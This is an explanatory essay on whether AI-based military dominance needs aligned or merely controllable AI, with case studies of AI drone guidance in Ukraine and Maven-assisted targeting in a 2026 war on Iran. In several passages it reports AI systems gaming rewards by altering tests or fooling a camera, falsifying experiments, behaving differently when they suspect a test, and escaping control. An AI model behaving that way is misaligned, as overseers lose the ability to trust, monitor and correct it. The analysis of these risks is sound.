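# Does decisive military advantage need fully aligned AI, or only AI that can be reliably controlled?

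## The question and the terms it depends on

Armies already use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, guide drones and pick out targets, which helps them fight better. Since 2024, support has grown in Washington for the idea that the first state to build AI well beyond human ability could gain a much larger advantage, one that no rival could resist, even with nuclear weapons. Strategists call this a decisive military advantage. The idea leaves open how far the winner would have to trust its own AI. Current systems misread unfamiliar situations, sometimes cheat on tasks, and behave in ways their makers did not predict. These faults might shrink the advantage, or leave it intact but make it more dangerous to hold.

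One answer is that a state needs fully aligned AI, meaning systems whose own goals match what their makers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. The other is that it needs only AI it can control, meaning systems that people can watch, correct and switch off, whatever goes on inside them. The Pentagon leaned toward the second answer in its AI strategy of January 2026, where officials wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes the line in *Off Target* (2026).

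The second answer is that AI powerful enough to be decisive would be useless or dangerous to its owner unless its goals matched the owner's. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took this view in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), likening misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on its own launch pad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy. It adds that an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

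The two sides often have different systems in mind. A program that recognises tanks in drone footage and a system that plans a war both count as military AI, but a fault that does little harm in the first could be disastrous in the second.

### How large a lead is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its strongest form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" consists of "technological and other advantages sufficient" for "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis. A plain "decisive advantage" is a weaker condition, in which a state's lead is large enough to impose its will on rival great powers, though this still requires much more than winning battles.

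*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, proposes a test for Bostrom's version. An actor passes if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The test includes will because a weapon gives a government little advantage if the government would never use it. In the early Cold War, when only the United States had atomic weapons that it could deliver, some senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely deaths, remarking that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The test is even harder to pass against a nuclear power, because the attacker must remove the rival's means or will to strike back, or become able to withstand the retaliation.

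A much stronger country can still fail to get the political outcome it wants. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the United States was the stronger side by every measure. Iraq is the weakest example, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein. Vietnam and Afghanistan fit well, because the side the United States backed lost power in both, despite years in which American forces had far better weapons than their opponents. The United States arguably held back in these wars out of concern for casualties, spending and its own voters, and a wide enough lead in technology might let a country win despite such restraint. But whether a lead is decisive still depends partly on the casualties, spending and opposition at home that a government will accept.

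### From automated research to dominance

The best-known argument that AI could provide such a lead is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". At each step of the argument, Aschenbrenner assumes some control over the AI.

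The chain begins with the automation of AI research. Aschenbrenner argues in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* that this needs no robots, because researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code and run experiments, all on computers. He expected developers to have enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Because they would be short of computing power for experiments, he assumed that a research effort about a million times larger would speed up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of advances in algorithms into a year. At this link, developers must be able to trust the results they get, and Aschenbrenner's own list of possible failures includes an automated researcher that falsifies an experiment. Developers can check much of the work by testing whether a new training method produces a better-scoring model, but a higher score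 can still hide a flaw that the test does not measure.

Next, the improved systems become superintelligent, and control is least reliable at this stage. Developers shape how current models behave partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kinds of answer they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, human raters "simply wouldn't know" whether the code hid a back door, Aschenbrenner writes in *Superalignment*. He calls the reliable control of much smarter systems "an unsolved technical problem", though he expects researchers to solve it, partly with AI's help.

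Aschenbrenner imagines the superintelligent systems then producing a century of military invention in less than a decade, with robot factories building millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. For this to help its owner, people must be able to verify that a weapon does what it is supposed to do and nothing else, even when they cannot follow the reasoning behind its design.

The last step is dominance. Aschenbrenner's model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a similar gap, and that a lead of months might suffice if AI improved itself quickly enough. Dominance requires machines that obey orders in the field. His examples of failure also include a drone swarm that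 oversteps its rules of engagement and, at the extreme, "a robot rebellion". He allows that an early superintelligence could instead disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone has built a new weapon, which would save time and remove most of the occasions for a human check.

The Gulf War is good evidence that technology can decide battles, but weaker evidence about conflict between great powers, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition wanted only to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

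Aschenbrenner acknowledges the control problem and, as a fallback, proposes keeping superintelligent systems in isolated research settings and fielding only the more limited weapons they invent. A state that did this could get much of the benefit of AI it did not fully trust, as long as it could test the weapons. This is a more serious version of the first answer than the Pentagon's remark about speed. But he doubts the arrangement would last, and expects circumstances to push the systems themselves into military use "fairly quickly".

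### Properties that a system can have separately

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required that AI for national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines all four terms but not alignment. The table summarizes those definitions, adds one for alignment, and shows what a system without each property might look like.

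| Property | Meaning | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | An interceptor that misses because of a software error |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions | A "brittle" drone that recognises tanks on grass and misses them in snow |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives | A model that keeps a habit its makers have tried to train out |
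| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it when they need to | An agent that acts faster than its operators can follow |
| Alignment | Its own goals match what its makers or users intend, even when nobody checks | A targeting system that has learned to seek the wrong thing, and finds it |

Steerability is the term closest in meaning to alignment, but it describes what the makers can do to a system, while alignment describes the goals the system ends up with. The definition of controllability doesn't include goals, which is why the first answer can rely on it.

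Reliability and alignment are separate properties. In 1991 a timing error in the software of an American Patriot battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery was unreliable, but nobody would call it misaligned, because it had no goal at odds with its crew's. CNAS describes an experiment that shows the reverse. Researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin in a video game, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge, as competently as before. It had learned to go right, and nobody could tell that goal apart from the intended one until conditions changed.

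Whether a system is unreliable or misaligned affects what a state can do about its faults. More capability usually fixes an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one worse, because a better targeting system with the wrong definition of a target finds more of the wrong targets. Engineers may also see an unreliable system fail in tests, while a misaligned one can pass them all. The Center for AI Policy blurs this distinction when it cites chatbots' invented facts as a reason to fear misalignment. A model that confuses North Korea with Italy is making a reliability error, which engineers can measure and plan around.

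Control and alignment become harder to separate, however, as a system better understands its own situation. People can correct a system only if they can see what it is doing, and some systems now behave differently when they detect a test. CNAS notes that in some of the misalignment tests Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved more often. An operator who relies on monitoring such a system is therefore trusting, to some degree, that it behaves the same way when unmonitored. This is hardly a concern for a drone with a few seconds of autonomy.

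### Cheating, and mistakes that copies share

Much of the talk of AI that cheats is about reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for doing well on a measure that only approximates what they want, and the system can learn to meet the measure without doing the task. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Code-writing models do something similar when they alter the tests their code should pass. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since late 2024, so CNAS treats the pressure to cheat as structural, even though some newer models cheat less than older ones.

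A user might call the arm unreliable because it didn't do the job, but unlike an ordinary breakdown, its failure was hidden from the people judging it. Anthropic's researchers also found that models that learn to cheat in one setting can become more prone to deception and sabotage in others. Telling a model during training that the shortcut was acceptable prevented this spread.

Shared failure occurs when many copies of a system fail together from the same cause. Armies have long made up for unreliable weapons by firing more of them, but this works only if the weapons don't all fail together. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 30 per cent chance of failing to recognise its target, about 700 will succeed, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 30. If the drones all run the same software and a single cause, such as a new camouflage pattern, makes them all fail, the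 average is still 700, but each time either all of them succeed or none do. Adding more drones doesn't reduce the 30 per cent chance that they all fail, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for the cause.

The same holds for software that analyses intelligence or writes plans. CNAS, a think tank, warns that if one model came to dominate American national security work, a flaw in it could become a single point of failure. It suggests buying from at least two independent developers, partly because many safeguards use one model to check another, and a checker with the same blind spot would miss the same errors.

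### Three questions for each use

AI systems range from tools to autonomous agents, depending on how much they do without a person. A tool does a bounded task, and a person or a fixed procedure decides what follows. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Military value often comes from autonomy. A system for cyber operations is safer in a sealed test environment but more useful on the open internet. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a key part of superintelligence's military potential is its capacity to act alone, which would make it decisive but would also make losing control of it most severe.

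An output is checkable if people can easily test it before they rely on it. Judging work is often easier than producing it. Aschenbrenner points out that a paper may take years to write and a couple of hours to assess, though catching fraud takes longer. When outputs are checkable, a state can use an AI system even if it knows nothing about the system's motives, because it trusts the test. For example, it can test a new explosive at a proving ground, but it has no comparable test for advice to launch a nuclear attack or a promise that a successor model will stay loyal. Aschenbrenner concedes that human judgement also fails when the AI is far more capable than the people checking it.

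The harm from AI errors depends on how serious each error is and whether many happen at once. If a drone flies into a field, its user loses one drone. More serious errors may harm the user's own troops, civilians, or everyone, if the error starts a war. Even minor errors can add up to a lost battle when they happen together, so a commander learns little from the severity of a single failure without knowing how many others will happen with it.

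The answers help to separate two kinds of harm. Some faults reduce the military gain, as when a weapon misses or stolen plans turn out to be fictitious. Others leave the gain intact but endanger the user or other people. The Patriot missile system has had both kinds. At Dhahran, a Patriot battery failed to stop an incoming missile, so it gave its owner less protection than intended. In 2003, Patriots hit the aircraft they fired at, but these were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three allied servicemen were killed.

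If the makers of a superintelligence lost control of it, the system would be as powerful as they had hoped, but they could no longer direct it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a superintelligence the United States failed to align or control could disempower both the United States and China. A system with lesser faults could still be useful, just as a missile that misfires one time in ten is still worth owning.

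A dangerous system can also lose military value because of how commanders respond to it. Commanders who see a system kill their own people tend to restrict it, put a person back in charge of each shot, or switch it off. These precautions reduce the weapon's power, even though the fault itself may not have.

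## AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies have let software take over the last part of many drone attacks before they could fully trust it. Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, more than 2,200 a day, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones carried out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into its target by live video. Only some of these drones carry AI, and most of those use it only for a narrow task.

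### From lock-on to impact

Terminal guidance is the steering of a drone in the last seconds before it hits its target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of it, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so pilots tend to lose contact with the drone in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and the link can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck hard to hit.

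CSIS describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, one of the most common guidance systems. The pilot enters a PIN code, which unlocks the targeting so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use it, and flies to the area by hand. If jamming interrupts the flight, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then searches the video for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, and the software flies the drone from then on. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour while the radio link works, but if the link fails, the drone finishes the attack alone.

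The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar module, a camera and small computer board that cost $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square closes around the target. One algorithm follows the target's movement, a second flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The software plays only a small part in deciding whom to attack. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, that the guidance system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed the mark roughly, it would adjust to the car by itself. He said that without the system he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

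### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone that searches an area and picks its own target is a different weapon, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is about that kind. Automatic target recognition, in which software marks likely targets and a person confirms one, falls between the two. CSIS found that Ukrainian systems could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat and two in good conditions.

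According to *Defining Autonomy*, a later CSIS study, such recognition was routine in Ukraine by mid-2026. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make every decision to strike.

Russia has gone further. *Defining Autonomy* describes its V2U drone as the closest thing to a weapon that can plan a route, find a target and choose how to strike it, but adds that no country has fielded a weapon that does all three. The same study says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with this unless "fully autonomous" means only that the drone picks its target. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that, as of early December, some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a hobbyist's computer such as the Raspberry Pi or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

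On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, though the autonomy may have covered only navigation and the final approach. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska, counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. He believes Russia is using the city to calibrate its guidance software. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI might be directing combat decisions by 2027.

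As of late 2026, both sides widely use terminal guidance, with people choosing the targets. Russian forces also use drones that choose their own targets, but nobody has published how many.

### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. If each drone hits independently with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones for each hit. At the midpoints of those ranges, that is 6.7 drones without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it. CSIS's figures are eight or nine drones per target without it and one or two with it, which implies an unaided hit rate of only 11 or 12 per cent.

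The unaided hit rate is the least certain number here, and the choice of baseline changes the result a good deal. CSIS puts it at 10 to 15 per cent for most missions with small FPV drones and 30 to 50 per cent for the most skilled pilots. But a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time and only new pilots fell as low as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The costs below assume a $100 guidance module and a $1,000 drone, the upper limit for an FPV in StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2025).

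| Who is flying | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pilot, no AI | 10% | 10 | $10,000 |
| Middle of CSIS's unaided range | 15% | 6.7 | $6,700 |
| Typical unit, by the official's figures | 40% | 2.5 | $2,500 |
| Any pilot with terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $1,500 |

The software cuts the cost of a hit by more than three quarters compared with CSIS's baseline and by about two fifths compared with the official's. It helps beginners most. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites data showing that the software can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use such systems in 30 minutes to a day. Making new operators effective quickly may matter more to Ukraine than the savings, because it is short of soldiers and a single FPV strike can occupy three to six people.

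There are reasons to doubt the 75 per cent figure, which comes from interviews with officials and with manufacturers who have products to sell. Manufacturers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The term "hit" is also loose, since the software usually brings the drone within what operators call a reasonable radius, which will probably disable a tank but may not destroy it.

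The module is worth buying even if the true figure is much lower. It adds a tenth to the drone's price, so it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by a tenth, for example from 40 to 44 per cent.

If half of a drone fleet becomes three or four times as likely to hit and the rest stays the same, the same number of drones scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Breaking Defense (2025) gave a much higher figure for Ukraine. It reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted half of its 2025 drones, about a million, to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 per cent, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

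### When errors stop being cheap

A miss wastes about a thousand dollars and some of the crew's time, and the crew can usually try again. At a 75 per cent hit rate, two drones give a 94 per cent chance of at least one hit, and three give 98 per cent. At a 15 per cent hit rate, a crew would need 17 drones for the same 94 per cent chance. Commanders can accept missing one time in four at this price, but they would not if each shot cost a million dollars. This reasoning fails for a strike that must destroy every target at once, such as an attack on a rival's nuclear forces.

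It also assumes that the misses are independent, and a convincing decoy can spoil every attack at once.

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS says AI can spot some decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main things that confuse target-recognition software. Both are probably true at different times, because the enemy changes its decoys after a model has learned to recognize them. Ukrainian engineers continually retrain their models for this reason. Between updates, every drone with the old model can make the same mistake, and a strike on an inflatable tank may even be recorded as a hit.

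Weather also affects a whole front at once, and fog, rain and snow degrade the camera images the software depends on. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reports that cloud and rain around Pokrovsk in October and November 2025 limited Ukrainian drone flights and let Russian troops slip through in larger groups. ISW did not think the weather decided the outcome there. But if the enemy attacked on a day when fog cut the hit rate from 75 per cent back to 15, Ukrainian crews would need five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

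Having spare drones does not make up for strikes on friendly troops or civilians. Target-recognition software sorts objects by type. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can recognize infantry, trucks, tanks, minivans and civilian cars, but an object's type does not show which side it belongs to, and the two armies share many Soviet-designed vehicles. With terminal guidance, the pilot has to tell friend from enemy and can get it wrong, and nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost. With drones that choose their own targets, the software has to decide, and a bad rule for telling friend from enemy would be in every copy.

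In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for government and military users, disrupted the Ukrainian helicopter crews and interceptor drones that hunt Russian drones. Kryzhanivska wrote that month that after three days, every mission relying on the service had reportedly failed. The cause was a supplier's decision, not an AI fault, but a faulty software update could have the same effect on a fleet that depends on one system.

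Ukraine has some protection against a shared fault in its guidance software, mostly by accident. It has deployed dozens of different systems, and Litnarovych counts around 500 companies making drones and related technology, so a flaw in one company's product does not ground the others' drones. The protection is weaker than it looks because many of these companies build on the same open-source vision software and may share its flaws.

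The clearest failure of a Western drone in the war was that of the X2, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio. It was built to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected enemies were insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan with little or no jamming equipment. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they had warned of this weakness. Between 2022 and 2024, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a successor, the X10D, which resists jamming and navigates without GPS. The company has shipped about a thousand drones to the country.

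The fault lay in the X2's radio, not its recognition software, and part of the remedy was to give the drone more autonomy. Shield AI, another American firm, also relied mainly on stronger radio links when it first sent its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to Ukraine in 2024. Later that year, a V-BAT with software that could estimate its position without GPS flew through the signals of seven jammers on a test range. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it a further 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike.

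### How long the lead lasted

Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which 10,000 were AI-enhanced. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones with AI targeting came into large-scale use in 2025. Pavlov and Hunder found that Russia had also deployed the technology by November 2025. Ukraine's lead in using it at scale therefore lasted less than a year.

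Axe sees more promise in the larger fixed-wing drones that Ukraine equipped with AI targeting in 2026. Starting that spring, they attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, and he thinks they may prove decisive. Russia had already done something similar on a smaller scale. In July 2025, according to ISW, a Ukrainian serviceman said Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one supply road near Pokrovsk, forcing soldiers to carry supplies forward on foot. By December 2026, a Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska believed that the lighter mid-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kilograms, could no longer disrupt logistics on either side. Heavier drones have partly replaced them.

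Long-range drones have followed the same course. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that Ukraine's FP-1 surprised Russian air defences in late 2024, then went through "a long and steep decline" in effectiveness before showing signs of recovery in 2026. Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones by September 2026. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia responded by planning to spend $12 billion on more of them, according to Russian documents that Zelenskyy described.

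This is partly because terminal guidance is easy to copy. CSIS notes that an enemy can reproduce a drone's hardware in weeks, though encryption slows the copying of its software. But Russia did not need Ukraine's code. ISW points out that homing and target-locking are specific, predictable tasks that need little computing power, and engineers on both sides can run them on cheap chips. The low price allows an army to tolerate errors, but it also helps its enemy catch up.

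Data may be harder to match. Ukraine gathered the equivalent of 228 years of drone video in 2024 alone, and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes how Ukraine lets foreign companies train their models on its combat data. But Russia also has a great deal of footage.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Some trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio signal to jam. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put their share at 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's. This makes it hard to say how much of Ukraine's success is due to the software.

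AI-guided drones have not brought Ukraine close to a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that lets a state impose its will on a rival great power. Litnarovych reports an estimate that drones kill or severely wound 35,000 Russian soldiers a month, though AI's share of that is unknown. The war is nonetheless in its fifth year, and Ukraine's advantage has helped it hold off a larger army but has not forced Russia to stop.

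The United States is nonetheless investing heavily in such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new headquarters on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It is due to begin work by October 2027, under a four-star commander. The Pentagon had already asked for roughly $54 billion for 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started with $225 million. The command's mission, set out in a memo of 30 November, includes "winning the cost exchange", the calculation shown in the table above (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

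*Defining Autonomy* argues that the first country to build software that coordinates thousands of drones will hold an advantage comparable to the one the first nuclear weapon gave. Ukraine has an early version of this software, Delta, which Russian military theorists have named as a clear Ukrainian advantage. Russia is now building an equivalent, Svod. If the nuclear comparison held, Delta should have given Ukraine far more leverage over Russia than it has.

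Terminal guidance needed very little control over the AI, and no alignment in any demanding sense. It is useful because nobody has to steer the drone over the last kilometre, which takes 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. People keep control earlier, by choosing the target and the moment of release, and the drone's short range and single warhead limit what can go wrong afterwards. Most faults in terminal guidance have wasted drones, and some have let the enemy move during a few days of bad weather. With drones that choose their own targets, people give up that earlier control as well, and a software error could repeatedly kill friendly soldiers before anyone traced the cause.

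## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war on Iran

In Ukraine, software mostly took over after a pilot had chosen the target. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used software earlier, to help decide which of thousands of places to hit. They reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

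### What Maven does and where people approve

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, according to Democracy Now!, and the data company Palantir took over. Early versions of Maven mainly picked out objects in images. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq. The monitoring group Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes.

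Palantir's current product, the Maven Smart System, covers most of the "kill chain", the steps between noticing a target and hitting it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described it in March 2026. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. It then proposes and ranks targets, identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a given target, and drafts a plan that covers the direction of attack and the munitions. Staff do the planning by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program.

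Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven, but accounts differ on how much it did. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, calls it an additional "reasoning layer" in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Summarising evidence about a target is a smaller role than nominating it, and the public accounts don't settle which role Claude had. In June the Trump administration told a court that it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*.

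Under American doctrine, military commanders decide whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Formally, then, Maven is a tool and not an autonomous agent.

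### A thousand targets in a day

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry put this at more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's pace. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on the programme that gives a rate of 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds.

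Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Brennan gives a defensive example, in which Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Speed is easier to justify here, since a false warning usually just leads a crew to take a detour.

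The best-known measurement of the staff saved by AI-assisted targeting predates the war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 sound decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people met that goal by dividing the decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

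These were exercises, and the comparison with 2003 does not isolate AI's contribution in Iran, because the aircraft, missiles and preparation also differed. But the claim that Maven lets far fewer people process far more targets is believable, and nothing in the war contradicts it.

### The school at Minab

The missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at around 10:45 a.m. local time. Iranian officials said 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). Other Iranian counts exceed 175.

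The evidence that the missile was American is strong. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial internal inquiry found within a week that American forces were likely responsible. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks. In May, Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump first blamed Iran, and on 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us."

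The school stands on the inner edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Cooper told Congress that the site was an active cruise missile base. UN-appointed investigators found no evidence that anyone used the school itself for military purposes.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. Sources told Reuters that the staff who prepared the target files appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. Anadolu Agency (2026) relays a July CNN report in which three sources said senior commanders had disregarded database warnings that information on Iranian targets was very old, after officials had exchanged messages about reviewing such targets again. The Decoder describes a missed note that identified the site as a school.

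The evidence for over-reliance on AI is weaker. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, lists it among the causes that press reports have attributed to American officials. But Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible, and it is still unclear whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

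UN investigators gave a somewhat different account in September. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), they concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not adequately verified it. They said this went beyond negligence to recklessness, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. A State Department official said the administration did not find the report credible. The two explanations could both be true if planners had a recent tip about the commander and an old record of the building, but only the Pentagon can confirm that.

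As of 26 November the Pentagon had published no findings. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). But the inquiry stayed with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering the standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

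### How a person in the loop can fail as a check

The simplest problem is the time available to check each target. If 20 people each work a 12-hour shift and divide 1,000 targets among them, with one reviewer per target, each target gets about 14 minutes. With 2,000 people, each target could get 24 hours of work. These numbers are illustrative, since Central Command hasn't said how many people reviewed targets that day. But the staff saving in the Army's result, which makes Maven attractive, also reduces the human attention each target receives, unless the software takes over the checking as well as the searching.

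Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that this will lead to mistakes. His argument is most persuasive for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a moving missile launcher. A naval base is a fixed target, and planners normally prepare much of an opening strike in advance. If the reports of warnings are right, people had time to recheck the Minab record before the war but didn't.

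Another problem is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models make this worse, because they produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and a ranking, and a reviewer may mistake that fluency for evidence.

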